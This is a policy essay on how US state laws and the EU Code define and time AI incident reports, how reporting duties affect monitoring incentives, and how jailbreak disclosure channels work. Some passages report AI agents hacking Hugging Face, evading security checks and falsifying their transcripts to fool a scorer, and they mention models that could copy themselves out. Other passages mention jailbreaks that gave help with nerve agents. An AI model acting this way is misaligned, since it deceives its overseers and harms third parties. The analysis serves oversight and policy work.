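A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

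So a developer could detect an intruder copying its best model, conclude that a hostile government now had the weights, and have no duty to report this to any of the three states.

The theft doesn't seem to fit the second category if a human intruder copied the files, because the model hasn't done any of the three things in the definition. A lawyer might still argue that it qualifies, since the laws count intangible property and a leading model's weights could be worth more than $1 billion. That argument would be stronger if the model had copied itself out, which could count as evading its developer's control.

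The states also require a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The rule doesn't cover a dangerous theft that hasn't hurt anyone yet, because the theft isn't a critical safety incident until somebody is injured.

Suppose criminals use a stolen model in an attack that injures people, a year after the theft. The theft would then become reportable, but to report it, the developer would have to know both that someone had stolen the weights and that the attackers had used that copy. The developer can't see what happens on the attackers' machines, so it may never connect the attack to the theft.

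The whistleblower section of California's law uses a broader definition, under which a theft of weights also counts if it causes "damage to, or loss of, property". That definition helps determine which employees the law protects when they raise concerns, but it doesn't change what the company has to report.

The EU Code is much stricter. It lists the exfiltration of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, so a company that follows the Code has to report it within five days. Its definition also includes unauthorised access to weights in secure storage, even if no one copies them.

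A company that hasn't signed the Code might still argue that it needn't report a theft because, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, the AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. The AI Office could reply that losing the weights is itself serious harm to property. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) on serious incidents doesn't settle the question, because it covers high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models.

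### What a company has to know before the clock starts

California gives developers 15 days to report after "discovering the critical safety incident". Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), developers have 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. Under the EU Code, the deadline runs from when companies "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident", and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

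These differences could matter a lot when a company is slow to interpret what it has seen. Imagine that a model deceives its developer in a way that meets the fourth definition:

1. On June 1, a monitor flags the transcript, but nobody reads it.
2. On June 20, an engineer reads it and understands what the model did.
3. On July 20, the company's lawyers decide that it was a critical safety incident.

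In New York and Illinois, the report would probably be due on June 23. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when its lawyers reached their conclusion, so the report was due on August 4. The attorney general could reply that the engineer had already discovered it, so the deadline was July 5.

If the engineer had never read the transcript, the reporting period probably wouldn't have started in any of the three states, because it is hard to describe a score in a log as something the developer has "learned". None of the three state laws starts the period when a developer *should* have known, although some data-breach laws do.

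The laws also don't specify whose knowledge counts. When OpenAI's responders found the agents' message board on June 27, the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about it. A company in that position would have a weak defence if it claimed that it hadn't learned the facts, since courts often treat what employees learn in their jobs as the company's own knowledge.

### Whether the laws require monitoring

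None of the three state laws directly requires developers to monitor how people use their models, and none sets a maximum miss rate or detection lag.

California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In California, the framework must describe how the company approaches "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", and New York uses the same words, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. A company that promises in its framework to run classifiers on all traffic and then switches them off could be fined. But a company can comply while doing very little if that is all its framework promises. Vague promises are also hard to enforce, and Stelling and colleagues found many in the frameworks they scored in 2025.

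Illinois will require a framework only from January 2028, so throughout 2027 it will have a reporting duty but no framework requirement. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls and check whether it followed the framework rules, which could reveal that a company isn't running the monitoring system it described. But the required audit doesn't cover the reporting duty, which is in a different section of the law, so the auditor doesn't have to search for incidents that the company missed or failed to report.

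Federal law similarly requires companies to report child sexual abuse material when they know about it, but expressly does not require them to search for it. OpenAI and Anthropic search anyway, which helps explain why they send so many reports.

The EU comes closest to requiring companies to look. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission thinks companies need to start recording this information before an incident happens, because otherwise much of it will be gone by the time they notice. Recording it in advance could conflict with the deletion of unflagged text after 30 days.

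Companies that sign the Code also agree to check outside sources, such as media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for customers and others to report incidents to them. Outside reports can reveal many incidents that monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That study covered operational incidents, so the share could be quite different for misuse.

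The Code also provides for monitoring after a model's release, but its incident rules don't specify how accurate the monitoring must be or how quickly a company must notice an incident. Sidhu and colleagues call the lack of standard monitoring requirements across all the systems they reviewed a significant gap.

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for published frameworks for reporting serious incidents and found none at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though these companies may have had internal ones. OpenAI told the institute that it had incident plans with on-call staff and escalation thresholds, yet in June 2026 its on-call staff advised that the ExploitGym run could continue.

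### Four cases

The table applies each regime to four kinds of event, assuming that the developer knows about them.

| Case | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen weights, no known injury | No report | No report | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Universal jailbreak found by a researcher | No report | No report | No report | No report unless serious harm follows |
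| Three months of illicit distillation | No report | No report | No report | Probably no report |
| Hugging Face breach | Arguably no report | Not yet in force; same definition as California | Not yet in force; same definition as California | Disputed |

A universal jailbreak doesn't meet the state definitions because it involves a person deceiving a model, and the fourth category covers only a model deceiving its developer. Under the EU Code, it would be at most a near miss. Companies include data on near misses when they report a related serious incident, but they don't have to report a near miss on its own. A developer could therefore know for months that a jailbreak gave people detailed help with nerve agents and not have to report it until somebody used that help to cause serious harm.

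The Frontier Model Forum thinks that voluntary sharing suits near misses better than mandatory reporting. Its members have already agreed to tell one another about jailbreaks and other weaknesses. The Forum argues that a broad legal duty to report would produce so many reports that regulators could overlook the serious ones, and might discourage companies from sharing early warnings voluntarily.

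China's approach is broader. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to report illegal content and user misuse to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute. But the rules are mainly about controlling information and weren't written for catastrophic risks.

Distillation falls outside the state laws because the copier takes a model's answers and never touches its weights. Even a loss of more than $1 billion wouldn't change this, since the model has only answered questions. The EU Code's definition of exfiltration covers "associated assets" as well as weights, but only if they are taken from secure storage, which excludes answers sent to a customer's account. A regulator could try to treat the fake accounts as a serious cybersecurity breach, or the lost intellectual property as serious harm to property, but neither category fits well. Anthropic probably wasn't acting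 on a requirement in any of these laws when it wrote to US senators about Alibaba.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that OpenAI may not have had to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They rule out three of the four categories of reportable incident because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth category, for deceptive models, has several conditions, and they find it uncertain whether the incident met each one.

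The first condition is that the model must have used deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might just have used every available means to solve their tasks, and the public didn't yet know whether they had tried to hide it. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research later found that some agents had tried to hide it by falsifying parts of their transcripts. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which isn't necessarily a safety control. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the agents also evaded automated security checks at both companies, so the condition looks much easier to meet than it did in July.

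The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena think it arguably did, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company.

The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases risk somewhat, and that this incident fell far short of mass injury or destruction. But the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three things the law associates with catastrophe. The Next Web reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. The case for reporting is stronger now than when Arnold and Llerena wrote, but the law doesn't define the baseline for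 measuring the increase in risk, so a company could still reasonably dispute that it had to report the incident.

Arnold and Llerena also see a problem with how this category is designed. Regulators want reports so they can find out whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous, but a company has to answer those questions before it knows whether to file one.

Only California's law was in force at the time. If the breach qualified, and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, the report was due by August 4. The report would have had to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualified, a short description and a note that the incident involved internal use, which is far less than OpenAI later published. The public can't check whether OpenAI filed a report by requesting it, because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

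In the EU, the main dispute is about which model was involved. The Next Web argues that Article 55 applies only once a company has put a model on the market, and an unreleased research model did most of the hacking. But a recital to the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", which suggests that incidents before release can count. Recitals explain how to interpret a law but don't create duties. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a small part in the breach, was on the market, and the Code covers cases where a model's involvement led to a breach "directly or indirectly".

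American officials have responded by investigating. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and weeks later Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena, according to The Next Web. These steps may produce far more information than an incident report would, but they don't settle whether OpenAI had to file one. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

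Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report model theft or loss of control over a model even when nobody has been harmed. They would also include unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. This conflicts with the Frontier Model Forum's preference for narrow definitions, but the Forum's worry about too many reports is weak for stolen weights. No leading developer has publicly confirmed such a theft, so a duty to report them would hardly overwhelm a regulator. The worry is much stronger for jailbreaks, which people find all the time.

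The two sides are closer on timing. The Forum warns against deadlines that assume a company has already worked out the cause. Arnold and Llerena suggest that if a quick report would interfere with containing an incident, the company could send a simple notice first and explain the details later.

### Knowing about a dangerous user without telling the police

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge suspect's first account in June 2025, about eight months before the shooting, and didn't tell the police. None of these four laws would have required it to, because nothing had happened yet that could count as an incident, and the laws don't require companies to warn anyone about what a user might do.

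The state definitions wouldn't have covered the shooting even after it happened. It had fewer victims than a catastrophic risk requires, and the model would also have had to do one of the three things in the definition. The EU's definition is broader, because a single death can be enough if an AI system indirectly led to it. But the attack happened in Canada, and the report would have gone to the AI Office only afterward.

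OpenAI has since revised its criteria for referring users to the police, but it can presumably reverse that change. British Columbia's lawsuit could have a more lasting effect if it leads a court to recognise a duty to warn.

A precedent from another profession is *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. The patient in that case had told his therapist that he planned to kill a woman, and later killed her. Therapists usually know who their patients are and can ask them what they mean, but a developer may have only text from an account with a false name, and the user may be writing fiction.

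A legal duty to warn would need a threshold, and a lower threshold would miss fewer attackers but send the police more false alarms. Suppose a developer bans 20,000 accounts a year for violent content, and four of the users later attack someone. If it refers every account, the police receive 4 useful warnings and 19,996 others, many of them about people who were writing stories or venting anger. If it refers only the 200 most worrying accounts, and these include two of the attackers, the police can investigate each referral properly but get no warning about the other two attackers. OpenAI's old threshold kept the number of referrals down but missed a case like Tumbler Ridge.

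### How many incidents companies have reported

The states haven't yet had to publish any figures. California's first summary of the incidents its Office of Emergency Services has reviewed is due from January 1, 2027, New York's first summary from January 2028, and Illinois's by January 2029. All three will be anonymised, and the agencies must leave out anything that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. All three states also exempt the incident reports themselves from public records requests.

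Members of Congress have proposed federal laws on frontier AI, but none had passed by early December 2026. The three states have already planned for a federal law. California and New York can let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of their own if it is at least as strict, though New York would still want copies of the reports. Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits, including audits of how companies report incidents. California's law also does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could replace the state's reporting duty with a weaker one.

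## Do reporting duties make firms look harder or look less?

A duty to report incidents could make a company look harder for them or look less. A company that expects its incidents to come out anyway has a reason to find them first, and its security staff can cite the law when they ask for a bigger budget. But if a company has to report only the incidents it knows about, it can also avoid reporting some by looking less.

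### A worked example

Suppose an AI developer expects one incident next year. Better monitoring would cost $0.5 million and raise the chance of catching the incident from 30% to 70%. Catching it would save the company $5 million by letting it limit the damage early. With no duty to report, the better monitoring is worth 0.4 × $5 million = $2 million, or $1.5 million after its cost.

Now suppose the company must report every incident it knows about, and each report costs it 8 in legal fees, lawsuits and lost customers. Catching an incident then leaves the company 3 worse off than missing it, so the better monitoring is worth −1.2 even before subtracting its cost. A company that cared only about money would choose not to adopt it.

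Finally, suppose a missed incident has a 50% chance of coming to light anyway, through a victim or a journalist, and that the firm then faces a penalty of 10. The average penalty per miss is now 5, so monitoring is worth paying for again.

| Situation | Value before the cost of monitoring | Value after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No duty to report | 2 | 1.5 |
| Duty to report, and misses cost nothing further | −1.2 | −1.7 |
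| Duty to report, and half of misses surface | 0.8 | 0.3 |

In general, let a be the increase in the chance of a catch, B the saving from a catch, R the cost of a report, s the chance that a miss surfaces, P the penalty if it does, and k the cost of the monitoring. The company's net gain is:

a(B − R + sP) − k

With the numbers above, the gain is positive only if at least 43% of missed incidents surface.

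Under the state AI laws, a developer probably won't be fined for failing to report an incident it missed, so the duty adds to R but not to P. But R may be small, since a report can be one confidential paragraph. If a report costs 1 instead of 8, better monitoring is still worth 1.1 even when misses cost nothing. On this reasoning, the state laws give developers only a weak reason to look less and hardly any reason to look more. A report that led to a subpoena or a lawsuit would cost much more.

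How much a developer saves by catching an incident also varies. It gains a lot from noticing that its weights are being stolen, because it bears the loss. But when someone uses its model for fraud, most of the loss falls on other people. If catching an incident saves the developer only 1, the better monitoring is worth less than 0.5 to it, even without a duty to report.

Staff may care about preventing harm whatever it costs the company, which the model leaves out.

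### What data breach laws have changed

Every US state requires companies to tell people when a breach exposes their personal data. The states passed these laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that had one with states that didn't yet. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to compare each state before and after its law, allowing for nationwide trends. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1%.

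That estimate is fairly fragile. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that an earlier version, with data to 2007, found a reduction of just 2%, and iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* quotes the researchers as finding "no statistically significant effect".

Even if the laws did reduce identity theft, companies may not have looked any harder for breaches. Romanosky and colleagues describe two ways the laws could work. Companies could improve their security, or customers who receive a warning could protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit. The data can't separate the two. Counting breaches wouldn't help either, since the number reported rises after a law passes simply because companies now have to report them.

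A later study by Kesari is more informative about companies' behaviour. It used synthetic control, which compares each state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar trend, according to Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reports that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average where companies also had to notify the state's attorney general. Notifying an official doesn't help customers freeze their credit, so the drop is more likely to have come from companies fearing enforcement.

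The effect seems surprisingly large, though. In two studies that Romanosky and colleagues cite, data held by businesses accounted for between 27% and 35% of identity theft with a known source. If those figures are right, notifying an official would have had to prevent about a third of the identity theft that came from business data.

Kesari also found that companies paid close attention to the wording of the laws. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches even when the thief had also taken the decryption key. Where states closed this loophole, complaints fell by 13.1%. Wei and Heim describe similar behaviour by carmakers, which denied to regulators that defects existed or affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the problems the regulator had identified.

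Breach laws are supposed to work partly because customers punish companies that lose their data. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing*, found no sign that customers left Home Depot, an American chain, after criminals stole 56 million card numbers from it in 2014. The company apparently learned of the breach from a journalist, several months after it began. The researchers compared 188 stores that had a competitor within three miles with 114 that didn't, over 20 weeks, reasoning that angry customers would leave only if they had somewhere else to go.

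The sales figures are too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to about 16% at the stores with a competitor. The figures for customer visits are more precise and make a fall of more than about 5% unlikely.

If customers hardly react to a reported breach, reporting duties could increase or reduce monitoring. A company loses less money by reporting a breach, so it has less reason to avoid finding one. But it also loses less if the breach comes to light some other way, so it has less reason to look. A 2007 study from a law clinic at Berkeley, cited by Romanosky and colleagues, suggests that companies spent more on security after the laws passed, but it doesn't show how much of the money went to detection.

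Companies may also keep quiet about breaches they know of. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared cyberattacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later exposed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% for the disclosed attacks and 3.6% for the withheld ones. This is most likely because companies disclosed the milder attacks and hid the serious ones, though investors may also have been punishing the concealment.

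### What deadlines have changed

Since 2018 the EU's data protection law has given companies 72 hours to notify a regulator once they become aware of a breach. Since December 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has given most listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident once they decide it is material, meaning important to investors. Neither deadline starts until the company knows about the incident, so these rules can speed up disclosure but don't directly speed up detection.

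Mandiant's median detection lag has fallen since 2015, but ransom attacks became more common over the same period, so it is hard to attribute the fall to the EU deadline.

A more visible side effect of the SEC's rule was extra disclosure. In early 2024, several companies used the new form to disclose incidents they hadn't found to be material, probably to be safe. That May, an SEC official asked companies to put such disclosures in a different part of the form so that investors wouldn't confuse them with disclosures of material incidents.

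### Finding out without writing it down

A company can investigate an incident thoroughly and still leave little for a court or regulator to read. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with cyberattacks. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

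The lawyers wanted to keep damaging findings out of later lawsuits. American courts protect many communications between lawyers and clients, but in 2020 a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its investigators' report on a breach. One lawyer said about 75% of their cases produced a written report before that ruling, and at most 25% did afterwards. Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* quotes a law firm's advice to "consider having no [investigative] reports prepared at all". Courts have remained sceptical of claims that such reports are confidential, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure*, so lawyers still have a reason to avoid them.

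When reports do exist, lawyers often edit them. One investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want the report to call a server vulnerable. Investigators also complained that companies forget advice they receive only by phone, and that security teams struggle to get money for a fix that no document recommends.

This is good evidence that legal risk affects what companies record, although 69 interviews can't show how common each practice is. It is much weaker evidence that legal risk stops companies looking for problems. Some lawyers toned down pre-breach security assessments or left bad ones in draft. But most interviewees thought the risk of companies skipping such assessments was "more theoretical rather than real", because the benefits far outweighed the legal risk they created.

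An AI developer's monitors produce scores and logs automatically, so its lawyers can't prevent every written record. They could still discourage engineers from writing down what a log means. In New York and Illinois, that wouldn't necessarily delay the reporting deadline, which doesn't depend on a written conclusion, but a regulator would find it harder to prove when the company knew enough to report.

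### Reporting too much

Banks must report transactions they suspect are money laundering. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, points out that a bank can pay a large fine for failing to report a transaction, but pays nothing for reporting an innocent one. If the fines are high enough, the bank's safest choice is to report nearly everything.

Suppose investigators can examine 1,000 reports a year. If banks send 1,000 reports and 100 of them concern real laundering, the investigators find all 100. If fear of fines makes the banks send 10,000 reports, of which 150 concern real laundering, and the investigators pick 1,000 at random, they find about 15.

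American figures from the time fit this story. The fines that FinCEN, the US financial crime agency, imposed for reporting failures grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports banks filed each year rose by about 20,000 annually in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 annually after 2001. Yet prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". Still, these are national trends with no comparison group, and prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

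US reports rose from about 840,000 in 2014 to more than 1.1 million in 2019 (Gao, 2022). *Know your red flags* (Meinzer, 2025) links a sharp increase in such reports to record fines on large banks.

An Italian study with a better design reached a different conclusion. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks that they didn't. Inspected banks later filed more reports, mainly when the inspectors had followed up with a reprimand, a fine or other action. The increase included high-quality reports as well as weak ones.

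In Takáts' model, banks are fined only when a missed case comes to light. The Italian inspectors also examined how banks monitored transactions and asked them to explain why they hadn't filed some reports, which probably accounts for some of the difference between the model and the Italian result. The Italian result is the best evidence here that oversight can make companies look harder, though it measures the reports banks filed and not the laundering they missed.

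The state AI laws are unlikely to cause a flood of reports because they define a reportable incident very narrowly. A duty to warn the police about dangerous users would be much more likely to cause one.

### Companies that don't have to search

US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material but not to search for it, and the results have been very uneven. In 2023 Apple sent 267 reports to NCMEC, while Google sent about 1.5 million and Meta more than 30 million. Apple's count would be lower anyway because it runs no big social network, but after privacy objections it had also abandoned a plan to check photos that users upload to its cloud storage. Its 267 reports are therefore a poor measure of how much abuse material its customers store.

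Google and Meta search even though no law requires them to, so a duty to report doesn't always lead companies to avoid searching. Congress also had a reason to leave searching voluntary. The US Constitution restricts government searches, and if the law forced a company to search, a court could treat the company as the government's agent and throw out the evidence. A law that made AI developers read customers' conversations to find crimes could run into the same problem.

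### Behaving well when somebody is measuring

Even a duty to measure can have gaps. Many American air pollution monitors run only one day in six, on a schedule the government publishes in advance. Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) used satellite data to estimate pollution on the other days too. The air was about 1.6% cleaner on days when the monitors ran. Cities were also more likely to issue air quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local officials helped to reduce pollution when it was being measured.

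The effect is small but shows a real response to a predictable schedule. Similarly, an AI developer that knew a regulator would inspect its alerts from the first week of each quarter could assign extra staff that week. The developer would find it much harder to prepare if the regulator inspected randomly chosen past weeks instead.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

American aviation shows that people will report a great deal if it doesn't hurt them. Since the 1970s, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent more than two million reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs the system and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the regulator can't use them to punish anyone. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the regulator learns of the mistake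 some other way. In terms of the model, reporting leaves the pilot better off, because it gives them protection they wouldn't otherwise have.

The system has proved difficult to copy. NASA also runs a version for railways, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it didn't work. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, since they compete fiercely and already withhold much information about their models. Airline unions help run some aviation reporting programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions.

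A more basic difference is that a pilot who flies at the wrong altitude usually finds out, so the system only has to get the pilot to report it. An engineer at an AI company can't report misuse that no monitor flagged. Protecting people who report makes them more willing to share what they know, which would have helped with the activity that OpenAI's staff saw in May, but it doesn't by itself give a company a reason to build a better monitor.

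### The evidence from AI companies

Writers on AI policy have mostly warned that duties and lawsuits will make developers look less. An AI Frontiers article quotes legal scholars who argued in 2024 that developers may avoid documenting risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". The article suggests this could be why some companies ignore reports of jailbreaks. In October 2025 one of the article's authors emailed SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. An understaffed safety team could also explain the lack of a response.

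Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Arnold and Llerena add that if a duty applies only to what a risk assessment finds, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, a company does best by skipping the assessment or doing it badly. For example, a developer could ask its model twenty easy questions about nerve agents, find nothing alarming and have nothing to report.

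These arguments about incentives are plausible, and the evidence on breach investigations supports the part about written records. But neither paper shows that an AI developer has cut back on testing or monitoring for this reason. Kolt and colleagues also argue the opposite, that having to report test results could discourage developers from rushing.

AI companies' public actions mostly suggest that they look harder, at least after something has gone wrong. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government shut down access to it over an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks. Anthropic then opened a channel through which anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of that model without signing a confidentiality agreement, even though a company could reasonably conclude from the shutdown that known jailbreaks are dangerous to its business. AI Frontiers attributes this openness to outside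 pressure, because Anthropic's programme for chemical and biological jailbreaks still accepts only approved researchers who agree to secrecy.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI extended its monitoring and Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of its own transcripts. Anthropic then published what it found, although the Philadelphia police publicly criticised it for the false tip. In the model's terms, both companies may have concluded from the breach that missed incidents come to light more often, and have worse consequences, than they had assumed.

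None of this shows that the reporting laws increased monitoring. California's was the only state law in force, and it arguably didn't require a report of the breach. The companies were responding to an embarrassing public event, and developers whose failures stay private don't face the same pressure. The laws' effect will also be hard to isolate later, because they cover only a few companies and began to apply at about the same time as these incidents.

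### How to design a duty that rewards looking

The model gives a rough way to compare remedies. This table starts from the bad case, in which a report costs 8, misses cost nothing, and better monitoring is worth −1.7 to the company.

| Change to the rules | Assumption | Value of better monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum monitoring standard | Company must buy the monitoring | −1.7, but it has no choice |
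| Protection for prompt reports | A report costs 3 | 0.3 |
| Penalty when outsiders discover an incident first | Half of misses surface, at a cost of 10 each | 0.3 |
| Penalty for any late discovery | As above, plus 10 when the company finds an old incident itself | −3.7 |
| Periodic aggregate reports | Each incident adds 1 to the cost of reporting | 1.1 |

A minimum standard is the most direct remedy, and Sidhu and colleagues have proposed monitoring guidelines that could serve as a first draft. But in this example a company that must monitor still loses money by doing it well, so it has a reason to comply as cheaply as possible. A standard that names a particular method would also become outdated quickly, because jailbreak detectors soon start to miss new attacks. A requirement to test monitors regularly and keep the results would probably stay useful for longer.

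Protecting companies that report promptly makes it less risky for them to know about an incident. In a survey of doctors that Wei and Heim cite, 72% were more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't use the reports. Kolt and colleagues suggest a similar safe harbour for AI developers, and penalties for false reports. But a careless company could escape responsibility just by filing quickly. To try to avoid this, Schwarcz and colleagues would keep the company's internal discussion of what went wrong out of court, but require the company to disclose specified technical evidence. The protection also wouldn't cover security work from before the incident, as Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) explains, so a company couldn't use it to hide years of neglect.

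Penalties for late discovery have a precedent. In 2020 Britain's data protection regulator fined British Airways £20 million over an attack that the airline hadn't noticed for more than two months, until an outsider told it. The airline then reported the attack promptly, but the regulator still treated its failure to detect the attack as severe.

Such a penalty has to depend on who discovers the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January 2026 break-in, but it found the case in its own records. A fine for the delay would have given it a strong reason not to search old transcripts at all. A fairer rule would penalise a company when an outsider finds something that reasonable monitoring would have caught, and reduce or waive the penalty when the company finds it first.

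Periodic reports that combine several incidents would make each one less damaging to the company reporting it. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and aggregate their reports so that they aren't punished for "proactively uncovering issues". But there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one a report described. Kolt and colleagues would therefore give government the names and anonymise only what other developers and outside experts receive. Aggregate reports are also too slow for an emergency, so they could only supplement urgent reports.

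The contents of a periodic report matter more than its timing. If it listed only the number of incidents, the developer that searched hardest would look the worst. Suppose one developer reports 12 incidents, 10 of which its own staff found, and another reports 2, both of which it heard about from victims. The second probably has weaker monitoring, despite its lower count. To compare their monitoring, a regulator would need to know how much traffic each developer had checked, how long each incident had gone unnoticed and who had found it.

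## What can outsiders report, test or audit?

A regulator that asks for those figures still has to trust the developer that supplies them. Outsiders can try to jailbreak a model themselves and tell the developer when they succeed, but they have far fewer ways to find out whether the developer would have detected the jailbreak without being told.

### How a jailbreak reaches the developer

Developers learn about jailbreaks from their own tests, paid researchers, government testers and published papers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty programme, British and American government testers, and academic research. Most came from experienced testers attacking safeguards already in use. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 hours of computing time.

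A researcher who finds a jailbreak independently has fewer options. Rich Barton-Cooper, who has found universal jailbreaks in several models, and Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, criticized the reporting channels in detail in AI Frontiers in August 2026. The table combines their survey with Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms.

| Channel | What it covers | Who may report | Confidentiality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
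| Anthropic, weapons bounty | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks | Accepted researchers | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No agreement to sign, but Anthropic coordinates the timing of publication |
| Anthropic, email address | Any jailbreak | Anyone | Unclear |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biology | Accepted applicants | Covers all prompts, answers, findings and messages |
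| Google, buttons in its products | Individual bad answers | Any user | None described |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded | Nobody | Not applicable |
| SpaceXAI, email address | Problems with models | Anyone | None described |

The companies judge the severity of these reports themselves. OpenAI's biology bounty has a fairly clear test because the challenge is fixed. In the version described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a single prompt had to get answers to five questions. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that researchers can't see the grading standards, and that a company has a reason to play down embarrassing jailbreaks.

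They also argue that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has no safe way to report a weapons jailbreak, which is a little too strong in Anthropic's case. Anthropic's bug bounty policy from May 2026 excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. The company also promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to sue researchers who follow the policy's rules, though it isn't clear that either promise covers jailbreaks. An email address also doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the message, as Barton-Cooper found when he wrote to SpaceXAI.

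They also complained that some programmes ran for only a month or two. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000, though researchers still have to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement.

The companies have reasons for these limits. OpenAI (2026) excluded jailbreaks from the public safety bounty it opened in March, citing examples such as a model using rude language or repeating what a search engine could find. The exclusion makes sense as a way to avoid thousands of trivial reports, but it doesn't explain why there should be no dedicated channel for reporting serious jailbreaks that enable hacking.

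Google argues that a bounty is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. They also tried Google's feedback buttons, but found nowhere to describe a method and received no acknowledgement of their report.

Confidentiality is easier to justify, because publishing a working weapons jailbreak before the developer fixes it could help someone use it. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements still bind researchers after the fix. It is also unclear whether the agreements allow a researcher to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Software researchers traditionally agree to wait a few months before publishing, and Anthropic's cyber programme is closer to that practice.

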